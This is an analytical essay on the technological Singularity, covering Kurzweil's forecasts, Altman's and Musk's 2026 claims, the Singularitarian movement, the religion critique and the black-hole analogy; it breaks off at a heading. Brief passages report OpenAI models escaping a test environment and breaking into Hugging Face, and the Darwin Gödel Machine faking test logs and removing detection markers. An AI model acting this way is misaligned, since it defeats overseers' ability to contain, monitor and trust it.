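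Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth. The simplest example is x = e^(e^t), a solution of Ord's equation dx/dt = x ln x, which stays finite at every finite time. Kurzweil accepted that his curve had no mathematical singularity. He wrote that growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that people whose minds had not been enhanced would see what looked like a break.

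Kurzweil applied the law to technical progress as a whole, which he thought was doubling in speed every decade. If the doubling time stayed at ten years, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 14,800 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. Kurzweil gave a figure of 20,000 because he expected the doubling time to shrink. Nobody has a unit for overall technical progress, so neither figure can be checked.

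Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his two main dates. He expected AI to match every human ability by 2029. By 2045, he expected people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, using microscopic robots in the brain to make the connection.

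Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity because he calculated that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He needed this criterion because an exponential curve doesn't determine a date by itself. He wrote of a "knee" where the curve turns sharply upwards, but where the bend appears depends on the scale of the graph. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in any ten-year period.

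Kurzweil also believed in a form of intelligence explosion. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. He argued that they would do a millennium of work in a year, including work on improving their own minds. This assumes that experiments and factories speed up as much as thinking does. Kurzweil rejected the bolder claim about the event horizon, though, because he thought people could reason well enough to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity. He also expected the new intelligence to remain part of human civilisation, whereas Vinge feared that it would replace us.

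In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates and gave large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, a central place in his account. But he redefined the Singularity as the merger itself, in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. Very rapid progress in AI might be enough to bring about the Singularity under the 2005 definition, but under the later one people would also have to join their minds to the machines.

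### Allen, Modis and Kurzweil's replies

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against the forecast for 2045 in *Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out their argument. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware. To get that software, people would have to understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these by 2045.

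They thought a "complexity brake" would slow the science down. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they argued that the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more about it, because every closer look reveals more variation among its neurons. Even a perfect map of their connections would leave much unexplained. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because we would also need to know how the parts work together.

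Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not appear to have read the 2005 book. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be as complex as Allen supposed, because it comes from the genome, and the part of the genome that concerns the brain compresses to about 25 million bytes. He added that software improves quickly too, citing a planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

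Neither argument fully answers Allen. The size of the genome limits how long the instructions for growing a brain can be, but not how hard it is to work out how the grown brain thinks. And solving a known type of problem faster is different from discovering how to build a mind.

A separate dispute is about whether change has accelerated over the whole of history. Kurzweil took fifteen lists of major turning points, from the first cells to the computer. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line, with the time between events shrinking towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected many of the lists, objected that the choice of milestones was subjective. The lists were also not independent, since two of the fifteen were Modis's own and drew on the others.

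Kurzweil's defence was that he had used many sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, so no one person's choices could produce the trend. Using many sources deals with individual bias but not with a bias that everyone shares, and people know recent history in more detail. Suppose they list one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. Each gap is then nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, and the graph is a straight line. People in the year 1000 could have used the same method to produce the same line, pointing to their own time.

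Modis also argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, and his own analysis put the fastest change near the end of the twentieth century. Kurzweil agreed that single technologies behave this way, but thought that a new S-curve begins as the old one flattens. The history of computing up to 2001 fits his description well, but it does not guarantee that a new S-curve will always follow.

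AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has hurt Allen's argument most. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but engineers built neural networks from scratch and trained them on huge amounts of data without first understanding the brain, a route Allen thought unpromising. They still understand only part of what happens inside the networks. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists results from six days of November 2026. Among them, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic and OpenAI also published proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of computation.

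Kurzweil was also partly wrong about how AI would develop, since he expected much of the design to come from reverse engineering the brain. His date of 2029 looks far more plausible than it did in 2011, though no machine can yet do everything that any human can. If one does so by then, that will support his forecast more than his law of accelerating returns, because he based the forecast largely on the falling price of computing, while AI companies have also advanced by spending vastly more on it. He could reply that his law allows for rising investment, but that flexibility makes the law difficult to test.

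There has been much less progress toward the merger. LaPresse (2026) reported in January that Elon Musk's company Neuralink planned to start mass-producing brain implants that year and to begin human trials of one meant to restore sight. These are medical devices, and there is no sign that they will lead to a billionfold increase in intelligence. The slowdown Modis expected has not appeared in AI, but his objection to the milestones does not depend on it.

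### Sam Altman's changing account

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the vocabulary of black holes to open his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He did not define the event horizon. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman claimed only that AI tools were helping people do AI research faster, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no system was yet rewriting its own code without people.

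Most of the essay is about accelerating change. Altman described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is a fair description of exponential growth, but every point on such a curve looks the same, so it is unclear what anyone could have passed. He also made forecasts, which would be impossible if the bolder event-horizon claim were true. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights, and the mathematical proofs of that year support his forecast. He also said that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. That can be checked too, although the word "may" means he would not be strictly wrong if they didn't.

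Altman's main thesis, that the singularity "happens bit by bit" as wonders become routine, is much harder to refute, because it fits both a year of astonishing results and a year in which daily life hardly changes. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi objected to Altman's reassuring tone, arguing that he was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

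By July 2026 Altman had become more definite. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI could now improve itself. The episode came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, said the break-in did not show that the singularity had come, because the models had not set their own goals or sustained themselves and OpenAI could still shut them down. His test was independence from human control, which none of Yudkowsky's three schools requires.

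Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December 2026. In July he had described himself as already in it. He may have meant a different event in December, or he may use the word loosely. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that there is no agreed threshold or set date, so neither statement can be shown to be wrong as it stands.

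His more specific remarks in December combine the core claims of all three schools. He said the trend was certain, but the order in which inventions arrive would probably be very unpredictable. He found it hard to intuit what models much smarter than people could do. He expected the next generation of models, given a great deal of computing power and some kind of feedback loop, to invent things that had been impossible before, from new chips to nanobots and space elevators. Observers could test this forecast if they agreed beforehand which inventions would count.

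Altman said, however, that he did not have very high confidence that people could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for them. In *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman wanted AI companies to agree on common limits to how fast and how far self-improvement may go. A week earlier, he and Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, had proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, so that people could still understand what was happening and make good predictions. Altman called this a difficult conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He did not think the limits had to last for ever, because he expected people to become smarter too.

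This proposal assumes people can choose not to cross the event horizon. Vinge expected competition to defeat any ban. A limit relative to human intelligence would also require a way to measure how much smarter than people a machine is, which is difficult when AI systems far surpass people at some tasks and still fail at others.

### Elon Musk's announcements

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has announced the Singularity several times in 2026, citing quite different evidence. In January he said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", and LaPresse quotes him calling it a point of no return, like an event horizon. He added that AI was growing exponentially. He was claiming both that change is accelerating and that it is irreversible. The growth can be measured once one chooses a metric, but the claim of irreversibility could be refuted only if AI progress were undone.

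At the end of that month, Musk called Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, "just the very early stages of the singularity". Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, cautions that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts. Even if the agents wrote everything themselves, their conversations are not evidence that they were designing better AI. In late July, Musk wrote that AI was already superhuman at many things and that "We are in the Singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

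Musk made two further announcements on 22 November. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum repost of a report by the news site Ticker, relays both. In one, he welcomed readers to the singularity because of a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software. Accident records could confirm or refute that figure, but safer cars would not establish any of the three schools' claims. In the other, he wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived".

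That is the easiest of Musk's statements to test, and on the usual definition it is false. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people in practically every field, and current systems are not. Two days after Musk's statement, Patel (2026) wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that superintelligence was still to come, though he expected it by 2030. Musk's earlier predictions are also a reason for caution. In 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) by 2025, and when that year passed he moved the date to 2026, according to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles.

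### Why many researchers use other words

Many researchers avoid the term "the Singularity", partly because of its associations with science fiction and partly because it combines questions they want to study separately. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential". The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

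"Intelligence explosion" refers to one mechanism, so researchers can ask which parts of the feedback loop need to work. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three versions. In a software explosion, better AI software is enough to keep progress accelerating. The second type also needs AI to improve chip technology, and the third needs it to improve chip production as well. Building a chip factory takes much longer than training a new model, so these explosions would run at different speeds. The software loop might also be too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, even if a wider loop could.

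Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly still, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Axios similarly reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. This definition gives observers particular things to look for, unlike a claim to be on the eve of something. Patel's forecast does too, and it also sets a deadline.

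Discussions of "takeoff", a word Vinge also used, are mainly about how long the transition to superhuman AI takes. A slow takeoff is compatible with an intelligence explosion. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, thinks an explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff might not require AI to improve itself, because people could make a large enough advance themselves.

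In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the research and grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The machines need not be conscious, improve themselves or surpass people at everything. A collection of specialised systems that automated most of science and industry over forty years would qualify, even if progress never accelerated and forecasters predicted every step.

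## Why did a movement form around the idea, and is it a religious belief?

Some people believed that in an intelligence explosion, the few who build the first self-improving machine might determine how it uses its power, and so what happens to everyone else. This belief gave them a reason to organise, and by the end of the 1990s some of them had begun to. Kurzweil's Singularity does not require a movement, because if technology accelerates by a law of its own, the Singularity will arrive on the same date whether or not anyone works for it.

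### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

They came largely from the Extropians, a libertarian group that formed in southern California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More. Extropians were transhumanists, meaning they wanted people to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. They hoped to live indefinitely through nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) or by "uploading" their minds (copying them into computers). They blamed government regulation for slow progress. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all belonged to the Extropians' email list, where members debated Vinge's Singularity for two weeks in September 1998.

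An Extropian called Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. Yudkowsky asked him for the word and narrowed it to exclude people who only expected the Singularity. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology, "and who works to that end".

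At twenty, Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to happen as soon as possible. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. The weapon he feared most was nanotechnology, which he thought would lead to a very short war across the whole planet. He also objected to delay because 150,000 people were dying every day. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he set 2010 as the target date and added that 2005 would be better. Yet he opposed banning any technology, even nanotechnology. He wrote that suppressing technologies was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires", and he opposed a nanotechnology ban partly because rogue states would then develop it instead.

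On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was his term for a machine that would be good to people, and he came to see the need for it gradually. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be supremely ethical. When he revised the *Principles* in April 2001 he still thought so, on balance, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would resemble kindness to us, and he described superintelligences that have no reason to be fond of humanity and break us up for spare atoms. By about 2003 he had concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

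That conclusion removed the reason to hurry. If goodness does not come with intelligence, reaching the Singularity sooner does not help, and the hard part is getting the machine's goals right before it is too powerful to correct. The institute had started out trying to build the Singularity, but it slowly shifted to working out how anyone could build it safely.

### Summits, a university and a new name

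In 2005 the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the investor Peter Thiel became an important donor. It held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Singularity University was a separate venture, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened in 2009 at a NASA research park in California. It was never a conventional university. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, by the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2010), reports that it started with a nine-week course for graduates and a ten-day course for executives, used Kurzweil's books as textbooks, and got some of its money from Google. The paper also reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places. The university's courses prepared managers for accelerating change, not for steering an intelligence explosion.

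The university bought the Summit in December 2012, and as part of the deal the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". The institute had also handed its teaching of rational thinking to a separate organisation, so it now did only research.

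MIRI's research was mostly mathematical, on questions such as how a machine should reason about its own future decisions or about theorems it has not yet proved. Little of this mathematics seems to have entered the systems that companies now train, but the problem and some of the people who worked on it did reach AI companies. Paul Christiano, one of four participants in a workshop that MIRI held in November 2012, later led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions and helped develop the now standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Open Philanthropy, which became one of the main funders of AI safety research, had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

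The circle also helped the AI companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the 2010 Summit and met Thiel through it, and he became one of their first investors. Altman wrote in 2023 that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find money and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had by then long stopped wanting to accelerate AGI, and that year he campaigned publicly for a halt. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a lecture in which Thiel, once Yudkowsky's donor, described the Antichrist of our century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the *Principles*,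 Yudkowsky had named the Luddites as the one group that everyone in his circle despised.

### The rapture for nerds

Thiel used religious language about his opponents, but critics have much more often used it about the believers. Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, in which Christ will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In Ken MacLeod's science fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used a variant as the title of a 2012 novel, and a reader in The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012) traced the phrase to MacLeod's book. The science journalist John Horgan made the comparison seriously in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, calling the Singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision, and an escape from problems such as poverty and climate change. Kurzweil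 replies that his forecasts rest on measured trends in computing.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) worked out the comparison in the most detail. He named three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation in the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books by Kurzweil and by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. For them, the source of alienation is the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. The new world is virtual, and people enter it by uploading their minds. Both men also thought the dead could return, because a good enough simulation of a person would be that person.

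MacLeod's joke adds a chosen few who foresaw what was coming, a feature that is not among Geraci's three elements. Moravec comes close to the same idea when he predicts that minds that fail to keep up with their neighbours will probably be eaten. The table compares the four features that critics mention most often with the writings of Kurzweil, Moravec and the young Yudkowsky.

| Feature | Apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky, 2000–2001 |
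|---|---|---|---|
| An imminent break | God will soon end the present order, as he has always planned | Machines will soon outstrip us, because technology inevitably evolves that way | It could come by 2010, but only if people bring it about |
| Salvation or doom | A kingdom without evil | A virtual paradise for uploaded minds | Utopia, or machines that take us apart |
| Immortality | The dead rise in glorified bodies | Minds live on as software | Endless life and growth, if all goes well |
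| An elect | The righteous | In Moravec, those who keep up | None, since everyone shares one fate |

The likeness is strong in the third column and less consistent in the last. Yudkowsky anticipated the charge of religion and tried to exclude it by defining the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He asked anyone who identified it with Armageddon to keep that to themselves, and he also ruled out a private Singularity for its inventors. His account may not reserve salvation for an elect, but it still gives a small group the role of saviours. He wrote that he could look any sufferer in the eye, without the ordinary guilt of a comfortable life, because he was working to end all suffering permanently.

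Geraci, writing for AI and Faith, overstates the match between AI researchers' talk and Protestant visions of salvation when he calls it "perfect". Apocalyptic writers describe a conflict between good and evil in which God is the judge, whereas Kurzweil sets mind against body and describes no such judgment. The belief may also have been less widespread than it seems. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, which was promoted on hobbyist websites, 30 percent had read at least one such book, but when he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the subject.

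### Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AGI

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political critique. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through the universe), Rationalism (the movement for clearer thinking that grew around Yudkowsky's essays), effective altruism (the attempt to do as much good as possible with given resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and its talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" lets companies evade accountability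 while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

The movement's descent from eugenics is partly real. Julian Huxley, the biologist whose 1957 essay made the word "transhumanism" known, was president of the British Eugenics Society a few years later. But this history cannot establish what people in the movement think today. Globaia notes in a guide to the paper that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to them.

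Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything. Whether this is good engineering advice doesn't depend on what Huxley believed or on the motives of people in the field. One could accept it and still think that AGI would set off an intelligence explosion.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the accusation of millenarianism (the expectation of a perfect age to come) itself echoes theological and ideological debates from the early and middle twentieth century. That may well be so, but a resemblance to older ideas doesn't refute either the accusation or the Singularity.

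### What the comparison can and cannot settle

A claim can resemble a religious one, or even have a religious origin, and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who recognized that the singularity at the Schwarzschild radius was not physical, was a Catholic priest. When he proposed that the universe began in a single dense state, some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. The discovery in 1965 of radiation left over from that state convinced most of them, regardless of Lemaître's faith. Geraci says that the movement's beliefs matter to public life whether or not they are plausible, and he does not claim that their resemblance to religion makes them false.

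Kurzweil very much wants not to die, and he will be 97 in 2045, when he predicts the singularity will happen. *The Singularity Is Near* promised that readers who survived until then could live as long as they wanted. His motive is a good reason to check his figures rather than trust them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Defenders also say that their claims, unlike those of a religion, can be tested. Some of the claims can be tested, and some have failed. In 2009 Kurzweil claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to lower his biological age to forty. *Machines of Loving Grace* observes that this does not seem to have worked. In 2024 he predicted that by 2029 "diligent" people would get back a full year of life expectancy for every year they lived.

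Religious groups also make testable claims. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes the Panacea Society of Bedford, England, which sent thousands of people a square of linen to dip in their drinking water as a cure for every illness. The society charged nothing and asked only for reports of the results, which fill a vast archive. Its last member died in 2012, still waiting for the return of Christ. How people respond when a test goes against them therefore matters more than whether their belief can be tested. The singularity movement's record on this is mixed. Kurzweil tends to move on to the next date, while Yudkowsky declared much of his plan obsolete within months and then reversed its central recommendation, which people don't usually do with a religious creed.

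The third reply is that many who expect an intelligence explosion dread it. Wishful thinking can explain why someone believes in eternal life by 2045, but it hardly explains why Yudkowsky expects the machines to kill everyone. This is evidence against the idea that the belief is only a comfort. It is a weaker reply to Geraci, because apocalyptic writing has always included terrors. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* compares the fear of superintelligence with Gog and Magog, the enemies whose coming brings on the final crisis before redemption. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whose work Geraci and Robinson introduce, traces both the hope and the fear to anxiety. Perhaps she is right, but a pattern that fits both people who expect paradise and people who expect extinction will fit almost anyone who expects something enormous to happen soon, including those who have good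 evidence for it.

The sociological account is strongest at explaining why certain ideas appear together. Superhuman machines, uploading and the return of the dead do not follow from one another. An AI system could far surpass us without anybody copying a brain. Yet many books combine all three, and Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that the technology alone is not responsible. Shinto priests there performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and a leading roboticist wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, but Geraci notes that popular writers on Japanese robotics did not necessarily share the religious impulses he sees in Moravec and Kurzweil. The account also helps explain why a few dozen people on a mailing list felt that they had found their life's work.

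The comparison with religion is much less useful for understanding Good, who reached the intelligence explosion from a definition and a few lines of argument and did not promise that anyone would live for ever. The gaps in his argument concern how much each redesign improves the machine and how long it takes. These are questions about research, chips and experiments, which studying religious texts can't answer.

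## How well does the comparison with black holes hold up?

People attribute four features of a black hole to the Singularity: some quantity becomes infinite, a theory breaks down, outsiders cannot see past a boundary, and nobody who crosses it can come back. In a black hole, the first two occur at the centre, where curvature becomes infinite and general relativity fails. The other two occur at the event horizon, where curvature is finite and the theory works normally. An article on the website Science 2.0 divides talk of the Singularity in the same way. In an "infinite singularity", something measurable, such as computing speed, becomes infinite. A "horizon singularity" is a threshold beyond which the future is harder to predict than usual.

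### Infinity and breakdown

Vinge's comparison was with a black hole's horizon. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied that he partly wanted to convey a "prediction horizon", a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. He thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he did not claim. He liked one commentator's alternative, "the transcendence", although it sounded religious.

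The equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) do become infinite in finite time, however. Moravec assumed that each added unit of knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. While people produce knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially. If computers produce all the knowledge instead, at a rate equal to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W. Starting from W = 0, this gives V = 1/(1 − t), a hyperbola that becomes infinite at t = 1. Knowledge also becomes infinite then, though it lags far behind speed until that point.

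Moravec's equations describe how fast a quantity grows, while Vinge's argument is about what people can foresee, so either could be right without the other. Machines' ability might level off at a finite point and still leave us unable to guess what they would do next, or computer speed might shoot up exactly as everyone had predicted.

Ord is not sure that anyone who works on hyperbolic growth models expects a real infinity, and he quotes Kurzweil doubting in 2003 that infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Ord treats the date when a model reaches infinity much as physicists treat a singularity, as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then. The model can still be useful until that happens. A hyperbola climbs so steeply near its end that it might fit for only a short time and still cover a huge range of capabilities.

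Of the four features, the breakdown of a model carries over best. But physicists can use the equations of general relativity to find where the theory fails, while Vinge had no equations. He expected old models to fail because a new kind of mind would be driving progress, and that kind of failure might not show up on any graph beforehand.

### What a horizon hides

Kurzweil says he means the horizon too. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he wrote that the metaphor does not refer to a point of infinity, and that it is hard to see past an event horizon because densities there are so large. He is wrong about the reason. Outsiders can't see past a horizon because no signal from inside can get out. The density there need not be large, since a horizon can lie in empty space, and a black hole with the mass of 140 million Suns is, on average, no denser than water.

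He was right, though, that we can work out what happens inside without seeing it. General relativity lets physicists calculate what a traveller would experience after crossing the horizon, at least until close to the centre. A horizon limits what people outside can observe, whereas Vinge was worried about predicting a future that people will eventually see.

In classical relativity, an observer who stays outside a black hole never receives information from behind its horizon. But a forecasting horizon recedes, because we learn more as a date approaches and can look back on it afterwards. Few people could have predicted how the AI proofs of 2026 would go, but mathematicians could check them once they existed.

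In September 1998 Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the Singularity as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggested to him a change like earlier technological ones, which the human mind was flexible enough to absorb. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He also thought "horizon" implied that the same person arrives on the other side. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child, who could be called an enhanced embryo, though that would hardly describe what had happened.

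His case is stronger for people who stay as they are. If machines improve faster than we can learn about them, we might be able to forecast less and less far ahead. Even then, the black hole is a poor comparison for our position, because anyone alive during the Singularity would resemble the traveller who falls in, who keeps receiving light from outside.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

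If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can know that it will bring abundance or extinction. In 1993, Vinge mostly avoided contradicting himself on this point by presenting both human extinction and a golden age as possibilities. Anyone who confidently predicts one of these outcomes can consistently claim only that some things about that world are unknowable.

The usual argument, given in LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis*, is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you are not. This supports only the weaker claim, that you cannot always predict what it will do. You might still be able to predict some things about it. In Yudkowsky's example, a chess beginner could not guess Deep Blue's moves but could still predict that it would win, and that prediction becomes safer as the player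 gets stronger.

To predict that a chess computer will win, a beginner needs to know that it plays well and that it plays to win. Chess players can take that goal for granted, but a superintelligence's goals are the main thing in dispute. Someone who forecasts abundance and someone who forecasts extinction can agree that the machine will get what it aims for, by methods that neither can guess. The first thinks its aims will include our welfare, and the second thinks they won't and that we will be in the way. Neither forecast requires knowing the machine's methods, but each is no stronger than the evidence about its aims.

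Physics lets us make some predictions about a superintelligent machine regardless of its goals. Vinge had suggested that after the Singularity, any goal that people can state and measure objectively might be attainable. The physicist Michael Nielsen objected, and Vinge accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable. As far as we know, for instance, no mind, however intelligent, can send a signal faster than light.

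Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many smart people, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down analysis. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that human minds can understand higher ones in a general way. He still leaned towards the view that they can't, but had come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than ours and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. He also wrote that if the transition is slow, it is "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like, which makes sense only if such speculation can get some things right.

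### A point of no return

Every path inside Schwarzschild's black hole ends at the singularity, however the traveller enters and whatever they do afterwards. Vinge's 1993 essay offers a better image for history, comparing the Singularity to an avalanche that small things set off but nobody can stop. He thought that people could choose the starting conditions and so make the result less hostile, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

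The comparison works better in another respect, since a traveller who crosses a black hole's horizon need not notice anything. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, from The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that people cannot perceive a transition like the singularity while they are in it. He imagines a caveman by a fire who excitedly tells the others that they are talking in words, and they assume he has been drinking.

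If Kelly is right, ordinary life in 2026 is poor evidence either way about Altman's claim that we are past the event horizon. Evidence that people could no longer stop or reverse what they had started would be better, and self-improvement alone does not establish that. Fortune (2025) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental AI system that rewrites its own code, faked test logs. When researchers tried to discourage this, the system sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the faking. They still caught it easily because they had a full record of the system's changes, which it could not alter. They could also have used that record to restore an earlier version.

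### Why an exponential curve has no knee

In *Singularity is Near* (2005), a blogger objected to Kurzweil's "knee" because exponential curves do not have knees. A later stretch of such a curve has exactly the same shape as an earlier one, with bigger numbers on the vertical axis.

Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and we plot it from year 0 to year 20 on a square chart just tall enough for the final value. The line looks flat for most of the way, reaches a slope of 45 degrees in year 16 and then climbs steeply. If we redraw the chart to run to year 40, the line reaches 45 degrees in year 35. The curve at year 16 is now less than a ten-millionth of the way up the chart, too low to distinguish from zero. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line.

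Kelly concludes in *The Technium* that the Singularity is always near, "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". That is right for exponential growth, but he goes too far in dismissing mathematical singularities in general, because the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) becomes vertical at t = 1 however one stretches the axes. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out that a literal singularity would require the doubling time to shrink to zero. The doubling times must also add up to a finite total. Those of Kurzweil's double exponential shrink to zero too slowly for that.

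Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but replied that its effects vary along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, also three doublings, with far greater consequences. This reply is sensible, but it places the bend in the effects on society rather than in the curve itself. To date the bend, one must decide how many machines are enough to transform the world, and that number can't be read from the graph.

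### Infinities that depend on the measure

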